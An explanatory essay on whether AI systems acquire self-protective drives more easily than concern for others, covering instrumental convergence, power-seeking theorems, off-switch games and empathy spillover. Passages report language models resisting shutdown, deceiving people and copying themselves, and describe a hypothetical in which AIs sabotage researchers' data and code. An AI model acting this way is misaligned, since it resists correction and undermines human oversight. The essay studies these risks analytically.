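# Why self-protective drives may be easier to instill than concern for others

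## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

A learning system, whether an animal or a program that improves by trial and error, can come to protect itself and to care how others fare. Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that self-protection develops more easily. If they are right, that is awkward for AI developers, most of whom would prefer machines that look after people and let people switch them off.

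Suppose an engineer trains one robot to keep its battery charged and another to keep an elderly man well. She can score the first robot at every moment by reading its battery gauge. No gauge measures the man's wellbeing, so she has to decide which signals from the second robot's camera, microphone and perhaps pulse sensor indicate that he is well, and how much weight to give each. Scoring the robot on his smiles might work for a while, until it finds a way to make him smile that does him no good. Training the second robot to care for the man also gives it some reason to protect itself, because it can't look after him once it has fallen down the stairs. The first robot's training gives it no reason to look after him unless it relies on him to charge it.

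The battery robot has a *self-regarding objective*, a goal whose satisfaction depends on the system's own state, such as its survival, energy or resources. The care robot, if the training works, has an *other-regarding objective*, a goal that depends on how someone else fares and that the robot pursues for its own sake. A *self-protective drive* is a lasting tendency to avoid damage, shutdown or replacement, whatever its cause, so either robot could develop one.

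### How a drive gets into a learner

Both robots use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that earn a higher score. The *reward function* is the rule that sets the score. Training changes the *policy*, which is how the learner chooses an action in a given situation. Many such learners also develop a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan, which guides them before the reward arrives.

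A reward function may be only a few lines of code, but those lines can greatly change what a program learns to do. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). A program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, but if the two signs are swapped, it becomes very good at losing.

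Even so, the reward function does not determine what the learner ends up wanting, because the learner judges its plans by the value function, which is only an approximation. In a companion piece, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but the value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, so they don't take it. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This comes close to rewriting the reward function to match the value function.

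The engineer can therefore fail in two ways. Her reward function may reward the wrong thing, as with the smiles, which leads to *reward gaming*, where the system earns a good score in a way she did not intend. Or the reward function may be fine, but the value function may assign high value to something that merely accompanied reward during training. This can happen to the battery robot too. If its charger always stood under a red lamp, it may learn to seek out red lamps.

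Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained differently. They first learn to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and often use reinforcement learning as well. A model could acquire a drive at any of these stages, and it can be hard to tell which.

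The claim also depends on a distinction between wanting something for itself and wanting it for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, and so wants to go to Main Street. Going to Main Street is an *instrumental goal*, while the espresso is a *terminal goal* if the person wants it for no further reason.

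Self-preservation is the standard example of an instrumental goal in AI. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. The robot will avoid trucks even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is smashed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls the general thesis *instrumental convergence*: sufficiently intelligent agents with very different terminal goals will share some instrumental ones. Later theorems on power-seeking make part of this thesis precise.

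### Three versions of the claim

"Easier to instill" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement comes from people who have different readings in mind.

On the *specification* reading, a self-regarding reward is easier to write correctly, as the battery gauge suggests. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares punishing an AI for lying with punishing it for getting caught lying. These are the same reward function, since the penalty only arrives when someone notices the lie. A penalty for the old man's suffering has the same flaw, because in practice it penalizes only the suffering that the camera picks up. Byrnes holds that nobody yet knows which reward function would give a powerful learner real concern for people. Evidence for this reading would be a series of attempts to write both kinds of reward for the same machine, with the other-regarding ones going wrong more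 often. Evidence against it would be learners gaming self-regarding rewards just as much, say by tampering with the battery gauge.

On the *emergence* reading, a system trained for some neutral task develops self-protection but not concern for others. Testing this requires looking for both in the same system, and researchers have mostly looked for self-protection. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that a system with competent goal pursuit, enough awareness of its situation and access to tools can behave as if it wanted to survive, though nobody designed it to. But the paper also warns that experimenters had closed off every ethically acceptable way out, or told the model of an imminent shutdown, specifically to bring out a rare behavior. Such experiments can show that the behavior is possible, but they are poor evidence of how readily it arises, at least until someone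 builds scenarios that push a model just as hard toward sacrificing itself for others and counts how often it does.

"Unasked" is also hard to define for language models. Human writing is full of people protecting themselves and people looking after each other, so a model trained on it may have picked up either habit by imitation.

On the *persistence* reading, self-protection, once present, survives further training better than concern for others does. This could be measured with an experiment like the one in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026). They took two versions of a language model that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence to make it less prone to self-interested misbehavior, and trained both further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement,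 while the other, which had first been trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, had lost 39%. These are single runs, so the exact figures should not be given much weight.

Nobody trained a self-preserving trait into the same model and tried to remove it, so the experiment doesn't establish that self-interest tends to return. Further training of this kind pulled the model back toward its original state, so whichever trait the original model had more of will look more durable. Work on compassion has the same gap. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that ordinary helpfulness training eroded a compassion for animals that earlier training had put into a model, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found that compassion taught through synthetic documents held up better under later fine-tuning than compassion taught through instruction examples. Neither tested a self-regarding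 trait in the same way.

Some of the three readings could be true and others false. For example, concern for others might be very hard to write into a reward function but also very hard to remove once a learner has it.

### Behavior and motive

A system that resists shutdown may not care about its survival. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviews the known cases of language models that deceive people, try to copy themselves elsewhere or resist being turned off. He thinks they mostly do so to finish the task or to serve easily recognizable goals such as helpfulness, or because they have slipped into a different persona. He leaves open that some have a "terminalized" instrumental goal, meaning that they first sought survival as a means to something else and then came to want it for its own sake.

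Helping is no easier to interpret, because different motives can produce it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes separates Sympathy Reward, which makes a person want friends to be happy, from Approval Reward, which makes a person want friends to think well of them. Both produce kind acts, but Sympathy Reward can also lead someone to look away from a friend's suffering because seeing it is unpleasant. Many other motives are neither self-interest nor concern for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions revenge, the wish to do one's duty and the wish to see great art preserved. An assistant that helps because it follows a rule to help would be another example, so ruling out self-interest does not establish concern for others.

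In biology, an organism acts altruistically if it lowers its own fitness (roughly, its number of descendants) and raises another's. A parent who wants a child to flourish for the child's sake is altruistic in the psychological sense but usually not in the biological one, because helping the child spreads the parent's own line. We can therefore infer little about motives from findings about how altruism evolved without first working out how the two senses relate.

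One way to tell motives apart is to create a situation in which they would lead to different behavior. If a model stops resisting shutdown once another system takes over its task, it was probably resisting so that the task would get done. If a person keeps helping when nobody will ever know, a desire for approval is a less likely explanation, though imagined approval is hard to rule out.

People usually state the asymmetry in a way that favors self-protection before anyone runs an experiment. They tend to count self-protection whatever its cause, but count concern for others only if it is terminal. The battery robot that is nice to the man who plugs it in is instrumentally helpful, just as the coffee robot preserves itself instrumentally. A fair test has to compare instrumental drives with instrumental drives, or terminal drives with terminal drives.

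### Knowing how someone feels and minding it

*Cognitive empathy* is knowing what state another is in, with no motive to change it. A torturer can use it to hurt a victim more effectively. *Affective empathy* is being moved by that state, so that the other's distress counts as one's own.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built both kinds into simulated agents. Each agent has a *homeostatic drive* D, a number that grows as its internal state departs from a healthy set point, and its reward is proportional to the fall in that number:

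reward = β × (D before − D after), with β a positive constant.

In their simplest world there are two agents, and only one of them can reach food. At each step it either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes the food, which restores its partner's. For cognitive empathy, the researchers let it observe the partner's energy level and changed nothing else. For affective empathy, they changed the drive itself:

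D = D(own) + w × D(partner).

The *coupling weight*, w, sets how much the partner's drive counts relative to the agent's own, and it was 0.5 in the experiments. Agents driven only by their own energy rarely passed food, even when they could see the partner's need. When the partner's drive also counted, agents shared food and kept both themselves and their partners alive for long stretches.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the asymmetry than it might seem. By the researchers' own analysis, an agent with a purely self-regarding drive always does better in that world by eating, so selfish agents had no reason to learn to share. The experiment does show that information about another's need had no effect without a motive to act on it. It is also evidence against the simple version of the specification reading, because writing concern for another into the reward took only one extra term.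 It was that easy because the simulation could supply the partner's true state, which the engineer with the care robot doesn't have.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that one drive is easier to instill than another, an experimenter must try to instill both in the same kind of learner, with the same amount of training, and measure the results on comparable scales. Few studies do this. Most examine only self-protection or only concern for others, and they use different systems and tests.

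The closest thing to a direct comparison in language models is in another part of the paper by de la Fuente and Conmy. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to give weight to animal suffering and another to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. Both traits took hold, but they were measured differently. For concern for animals, another model graded answers to 200 prompts from 0 to 5. For self-preservation, a judge graded 36 staged conversations of up to eight turns, about shutdowns, replacements and similar events, from 1 to 10. The scores can't be compared directly because the two scales have no common unit, and because a model under repeated pressure in conversation has more chances to show a trait than one that answers a single question. The study set out to test whether training on the reasons for a behavior makes it generalize better, so this mismatch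 is not a fault in it.

A test of whether self-protective drives are easier to instill than concern for others could count how many training examples each trait needs before it appears in, say, half of the situations that call for it. The test would have to match the situations for difficulty and for what the model gives up by acting on the trait, because a model gives up nothing by saying something kind about shrimp. It would also have to measure how much of each trait the model had before this training.

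### Who holds which view

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares support the self-protection half of the claim, since they expect almost any capable agent to protect itself. Byrnes supplies much of the case that concern for others will not arise by default, notably in *Against empathy-by-default*, where he argues that any spillover of value from oneself to others is soon unlearned. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion from evolution, expecting natural selection among AI systems to favor selfish ones.

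In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply directly to Hendrycks. Boudry restates their view in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026): AI will not develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people let it evolve through blind selection. Beren Millidge challenges the idea that concern for others is harder to instill. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that a basic form of empathy may arise by default even in a learner with a purely selfish reward. Carlsmith takes strange and dangerous motives seriously, but also thinks that early training on human text makes human concepts such as helpfulness more likely to shape models' motives.

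Most of these writers address only one half of the comparison. Even if Boudry is right that machines will not fear death, and Byrnes is right that they will not care about people by default, we still wouldn't know which drive is easier to instill.

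## Why self-protection follows from many different goals

Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting self-protection in machines that nobody built to protect themselves. It extends an argument that Steve Omohundro published in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* says that Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics rather than a theory of machine psychology. He argued that any system that pursues a goal efficiently will try to improve itself, keep its goals from changing, acquire resources and stay in operation. Even a program whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to resist being switched off in the middle of a game.

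Spelled out, the argument about shutdown has four steps:

1. An agent has a goal, and it picks the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For most goals, the agent's own work makes success more likely, and it can't work once it is off.
3. So staying on makes success more likely.
4. So the agent will act to stay on, unless that costs more than it gains.

Bostrom added that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so cleverness alone won't give a machine goals that make it stand aside.

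Some robots have no reason to stay on. A robot whose goal is to be off by noon has no reason to keep running after that, and a robot has no reason to keep running if another machine will finish its job just as well. The argument that self-protection follows from many different goals therefore depends on how common such cases are.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to count the goals that favour self-protection. Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or stay on and settle permanently into one of three jobs: sorting parcels, watering plants or patrolling a car park. We don't know its reward function, so we give each of the four outcomes a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot chooses the outcome with the highest reward. Being off has the highest reward one time in four, so staying on is optimal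 for 75% of reward functions. With n jobs the share is n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine jobs and 99% for 99 jobs.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards evenly from 0 to 1. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest number in only six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for *Markov decision processes*. These are simplified worlds with a finite list of states, a finite list of actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state carries a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The agent sees which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, meaning that it never makes a mistake. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants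 from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the robot's case, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. The point at which all three jobs are still open has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three. (That this equals the share of reward functions above is an accident of drawing rewards uniformly.)

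Their first main result is that if one state's options include a relabeled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" means that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the first state has more power in at least as many shuffles as the second does.

Another result covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any one given state where they could stay forever, whether that state is watering plants or being shut down. In a richer world, though, a robot could water plants for a while and move on, whereas it can't leave the off state, so it has to avoid entering that state at all. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

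### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The fourth step of the argument has the same weakness. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to obey people may let someone switch it off before it has fetched the coffee.

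Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this, partly because an agent could seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity. His argument seems right, but it doesn't weaken the case that self-protection follows from many different goals.

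His "Dreamland" example does challenge it. The example replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If our robot can choose among nine such dreams and three jobs, the highest of the twelve random rewards falls in Dreamland for 75% of reward functions, so those functions favor going to sleep. If real agents would behave like this, designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding dreams. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, counting states was a poor way to predict its behavior.

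The second possibility is more plausible, but it weakens the theorems more than the informal argument. A robot that wants to sort parcels can't sort any in a dream or while it is off, so it avoids both for the reason Omohundro gives, however many dreams there are.

Critics also object that trained systems are not random draws from the set of optimal policies. Thorstad imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him rob her, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to reassign the values so that they favor crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime.

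Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to write a good reward function, that real policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything. But they reply that researchers keep pushing learned policies toward optimal ones, and that reward functions which don't favor harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes these theorems, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to the later theorems too, since most of those theorems build on the same model.

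The critics have the stronger argument when developers are deliberately aiming at a goal. Almost no string of letters is a sentence, but people write sentences all day because they don't type at random. Likewise, the rarity of reward functions that favor shutdown is little evidence about whether a developer who wants one can get it. It is better evidence about goals that nobody was aiming for, such as side effects of training for something else. The theorems therefore support the emergence reading of the claim, that self-protection appears without anyone asking for it, more than the specification reading.

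Other critics doubt how much follows from instrumental reasoning alone. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives agents random desires, and finds that they tend to favor choices that leave less to chance and to preserve their desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that we can't show machines will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent has one fewer reason to resist retraining. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two existing kinds of account supports dangerous convergence.

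### When a machine has reason to leave its switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a kind of goal that removes the incentive to resist shutdown. In their model, a robot tries to maximize what a human values but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, U, could be positive or negative. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

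Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she knows which it is and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would be bad. So the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this gain as Δ, the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. For a rational human they show that

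Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

Here that is the smaller of 6 and 4. Δ is never negative, because the robot treats the human's decision as information about what she wants, and free information can't leave it worse off. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should still wait as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, even a 1% error rate gives it a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Their model of human error is more realistic than the one here, because people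 in it err more often when little is at stake.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless. In the paper's simulations, the loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn the human's preferences only from her decision. If it has other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

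Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a helpful machine can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth the following to both of them:

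| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which earns an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, and the average rises to 7/4. Although the assistant has the same payoff as the human, their best joint policy has it sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often.

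*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models shutdown as a game in which a robot serves human preferences. It adds a requirement that a system shouldn't force its own shutdown either, and should keep pursuing its objectives while it is on.

### Whether the argument also yields concern for others

The four steps also work with another person in place of the agent. For many goals, other people's work makes success more likely, and they can't work if they are ill or dead, so the agent has a reason to look after them.

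Suppose the battery robot needs the old man to plug it in. His help is worth 5 units a day to the robot, and looking after him uses up 2, so it gains 3 a day and will call a doctor if he collapses. Then the company installs a charging dock that does the same job but uses up only 1 unit a day. The robot now gains 4 a day by using the dock, and no longer has a reason to call a doctor for him.

Instrumental care for others lasts only while they are useful. Instrumental self-protection has the same limit, but an agent usually stays useful to its own plans for longer, because it has to carry them out and can replace a helper more easily than itself. Self-protection therefore has an advantage over care for others when both are instrumental. The advantage disappears if a second robot can do the same work, since the first then has no instrumental reason to prefer itself.

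In one of Gallow's arguments, as Thorstad reports it, machines have another reason to keep people around, because disempowering them might leave fewer agents to interact with and so close off options. But a machine could want to trade with people without caring whether they are happy. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. Giving weight to others' welfare could greatly change how a powerful machine behaves, but it is a separate goal that doesn't follow from seeking power.

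The argument also gives no reason to think that a machine's own survival is easier to instill as a terminal goal than someone else's survival.

The same four steps apply to the care robot, whose terminal goal is the old man's wellbeing. Suppose his wellbeing is 10 with the robot running and 4 without it. The robot then has a reason, purely for his sake, to object if a visitor tries to unplug it. The same is true of the toddler's car. Self-protection therefore does not prove selfishness, which also matters for interpreting the shutdown tests on released language models. A better test would be to offer the man a robot that would raise his wellbeing to 12. If the care robot's only goal is his wellbeing, it should accept being unplugged.

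### Why a machine might not want a better successor

Whether the care robot accepts a better replacement depends on its exact goal. It would accept one if the goal is for the man to be well, but it would have a reason to resist if the goal is to make him well itself, because the replacement would take over that role.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system's goals are likely to refer to the system itself by default, because they will resemble what earned it reward in training. Training usually has to reward a system for its own actions. A program rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little about making paper clips.

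If Salib is right, training meant to produce concern for someone else may also produce a self-protective drive. But the argument doesn't settle which goal the care robot learns. During training, it may be the only one looking after the man, so it would earn the same reward whether its goal is for him to be well or to be the one who makes him well. An experiment could distinguish these goals by letting another robot do some of the caring and seeing whether the first one interferes.

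Salib uses the point to question the common prediction that an AI able to improve itself will do so repeatedly, until nobody can control it. The prediction follows from treating self-improvement as a convergent instrumental goal, as most lists of such goals do, because a more capable system can achieve almost any goal more effectively. Salib argues that a more capable system also threatens its predecessor in the same way that it threatens people. Suppose a paper-clip machine builds a more capable one, and each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. The new machine has a reason to eliminate the old one, because they compete for metal.

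Giving both machines the same reward function wouldn't necessarily help, because they could still learn different goals from it, just as the battery robot might learn to seek out red lamps. The old machine might value bending metal, while the new one might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. The old machine would then see the cast metal as a waste. Making an exact copy of itself wouldn't solve the problem either if the old machine's goal is to maximize the metal that *it* bends.

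Whether a machine would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it wants. Salib argued that these get harder in that order, since most people could understand the danger, few could advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody had worked out how to give a powerful system the right goals. The most likely outcome would then be a machine that could improve itself but chose to wait, so Salib predicted that AI progress would level off for a time around human-level ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

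Salib suggests that AI systems that show this restraint might also cooperate to hold back human researchers, by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. The restraint disappears if a machine can reliably pass on its goals to its successor. Salib allows that such a machine might gladly accept replacement, as the care robot would if it only wanted the man to be well.

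### A survival instinct that needs no goal

A learner can also come to avoid its own destruction even when its reward function gives it no reason to. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which studied programs that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Such a program can't check what happens in situations outside the recordings, so modern algorithms make it pessimistic, which means it treats actions that lead outside the data as bad.

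Li and colleagues ran one of their tests on the hopper, a simulated robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. They trained agents on the same recorded behavior, using either the true reward or one of three wrong ones: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the recorded behavior, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, though none of the wrong rewards encouraged this. In all, the researchers trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on a range of movement and manipulation tasks.

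This happens because recordings of the hopper stop when it falls. A fall therefore takes the agent into situations that the data don't cover, which it treats as bad, while staying upright keeps it in situations that they do. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximizing the given reward while staying within the situations that the data cover. If nearly every way of staying within them also performs the task well, a wrong reward does little harm.

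The effect fails when the data lack this bias. In another movement task, the half-cheetah, every recording lasted 1,000 steps regardless of how well the robot did, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behavior or a simple imitation of it. Wrong rewards also did worse than the true one on recordings that mixed many styles of behavior, because agents had more ways to stay within the data without doing the task well. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown had separately seen agents learn well from zero or random rewards but had not fully explained why.

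"Survival" here means staying in familiar situations, which amounts to self-preservation only because the recordings stop when the robot falls. If the recordings included thousands of uneventful shutdowns and continued after each one, a pessimistic learner would have no special reason to avoid shutdown.

The same mechanism could protect other people. If engineers stopped recording whenever a patient was about to come to harm, a pessimistic learner might avoid harming patients without any reward for doing so. Li and colleagues suggest it could be used in medicine, where harming patients to collect examples of what not to do would be unethical. In a preliminary test on a safety benchmark, they deleted every unsafe step from the data and trained ordinary algorithms on the rest. These algorithms performed about as well as the best specialized methods, and the agents mostly behaved safely, except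 on one group of tasks where other methods also struggled.

Pessimism therefore favors self-protection only if recordings end more often because the machine was damaged than because someone else was harmed. That seems likely in robotics, where a simulator can detect a fall automatically but harm to a patient may go unrecorded unless somebody notices it.

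## Reading one's own state and inferring someone else's

Rewards based on an agent's own state may be easier to write correctly because the agent can sense that state directly. Hunger and pain reach an animal's brain through dedicated nerves, and a robot's charge reaches its computer through a wire from the battery. But both the animal and the robot have to infer anyone else's pain from faces, voices and behavior, using a learned model of the world, and it is hard to attach a reward to what such a model infers.

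### A reward that needs only a gauge

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to derive a reward from homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, energy and other bodily states within healthy limits. The result is the reward that the food-sharing agents of Yoshida and Man earned, the fall in the drive D from one step to the next:

reward = β × (D now − D next)

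Each of those agents has an energy level that is either high or low. The researchers gave high energy a desirability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05, and defined the drive as minus the natural logarithm of desirability. The drive is therefore 0.051 when energy is high and 2.996 when it is low. With β = 1, an agent that eats while its energy is low receives a reward of 2.996 − 0.051, or about 2.9. If its energy drops again, it loses the same amount.

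With a finer gauge, the same rule produces some familiar features of appetite. Suppose the battery robot's set point is 80% charge and its drive is the square of the distance from 80. Charging from 50% to 60% lowers the drive from 900 to 400, which gives a reward of 500. Charging from 70% to 80% gives a reward of only 100, and going on to 90% gives a penalty of 100. So ten points of charge bring more reward when the battery is emptier, and overcharging is penalized, without a separate rule for either.

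The formula also rewards foresight. If γ is the discount rate, the rewards over a long run add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow. The agent can't change D₀, so it earns the most by keeping its drive low from then on. (If γ were exactly 1, the steps in between would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to hurry back to its set point.) In one simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, a bell rang before each spell of cold, and the agent learned to start shivering at the bell.

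All this takes one gauge for each bodily state. Gauges can be wrong. A worn battery may read full, and Yoshida and colleagues note that animals also have to estimate their internal states. More importantly, gauges detect only some of the threats that a self-protective drive covers. They can register damage and low charge, but not the company's plan to replace the robot next month. To fear replacement, the robot would have to understand the plan through its learned model of the world, just as it would have to use that model to understand that the old man is lonely. The advantage of a direct signal therefore applies to charge, heat and damage, but not to everything that matters for survival.

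### Concepts without labels

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes calls the difficulty with learned models the *symbol grounding problem*. In his example, an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. Byrnes attributes the sting to a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, where he thinks genes build the brain's reward function. But your understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in the cortex, and you learned everything in it during your lifetime, including who Rita is and how people hint at things. Genes can't wire the circuit to that pattern in advance, because the pattern didn't exist when your brain formed and nobody else's brain has quite the same one.

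A learner needs some signal of whether it got the answer right. The stomach supplies one for hunger, but no organ detects what Rita really thinks, so saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't help much.

The engineer with the care robot has the same problem, because she writes the reward function before the robot has learned anything. After months of video, some pattern in its network will probably correspond to the man being in pain. That pattern has no label, and it may appear elsewhere in the network if she retrains the robot. Unlike genes, she can ask nurses to label a few thousand clips, show the clips to the trained robot and search for the pattern that best matches the labels. But this gives her a detector for what nurses can see in clips, so it will miss pain that the man hides. A robot rewarded for reducing the pattern's activity may also find ways to do so that don't help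 him.

Some signals about others are direct. Byrnes thinks that animals are born with crude detectors for the faces, voices or smells of their own species. A rat might even find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding without understanding anything about it. He mentions this as a possible explanation for experiments in which rats chose the maze arm that helped another rat. A designer could similarly reward a robot for the sound of laughter. That reward would be as easy to write as one for battery charge, but it would reward the sound rather than anyone's happiness, so the robot could earn it by playing a recording.

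### Millidge's case for spillover

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that a learner with a purely selfish reward function can come to value what happens to others through *spillover*, in which value learned for its own situation extends to a similar situation of someone else. If he is right, an engineer may not need to specify another person's pain in the reward function.

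Millidge's argument starts from the fact that a learner cannot experience every situation, so it has to estimate the reward of new ones from their resemblance to old ones. It does this with what Millidge calls a learned reward model, which serves as its value function. The model works from the learner's compressed descriptions of what is going on. A good compression describes the same kind of event in much the same way, whoever it happens to, so "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" get similar descriptions. A value function that has learned that the first is bad will treat the second as somewhat bad too. To avoid this, the learner would need two versions of every concept, one for itself and one for others, which Millidge estimates would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.

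In a toy version, a learner describes injuries with two features, "someone is hurt" and "it is my injury", and predicts the penalty for an injury by adding a number for each feature present. Each of its own injuries carries a penalty of 10. Both features are present every time it is injured, so a standard learning rule that starts from zero splits the penalty evenly and settles on 5 for each. When the learner then sees somebody else hurt, only "someone is hurt" applies, and it predicts a penalty of 5. It therefore treats the other's injury as half as bad as its own, although its reward function covers only itself.

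Millidge predicts from his theory that empathy should be stronger toward those who resemble the learner, should come in degrees, and may grow as models become more capable. He cites large studies in which people empathize more with their own group and with species more closely related to humans. He also cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. These findings fit his theory but aren't strong evidence for it, because natural selection could also have produced a drive that favors relatives and allies. Testing the prediction about capability in machines that never evolved would better distinguish the two explanations.

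### Tofu and feta

Byrnes thinks this argument is plainly wrong. His reply in *Against empathy-by-default* begins with tofu and feta, which look alike and which you can pick up with a fork. A child who loves tofu might expect to love feta when first seeing it. That expectation lasts until the first bite, or until someone explains that feta is a different food. Adults' feelings about one have no direct effect on their feelings about the other.

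He then compares eating tofu yourself with watching your friend Ahmed eat it. You taste the tofu and feel full only when you're the one eating. A mind that predicts the world at all well has to represent these as different events, so it can learn to value them differently. Each time the value function predicts a reward from Ahmed's meal, no reward arrives, and the error lowers the prediction.

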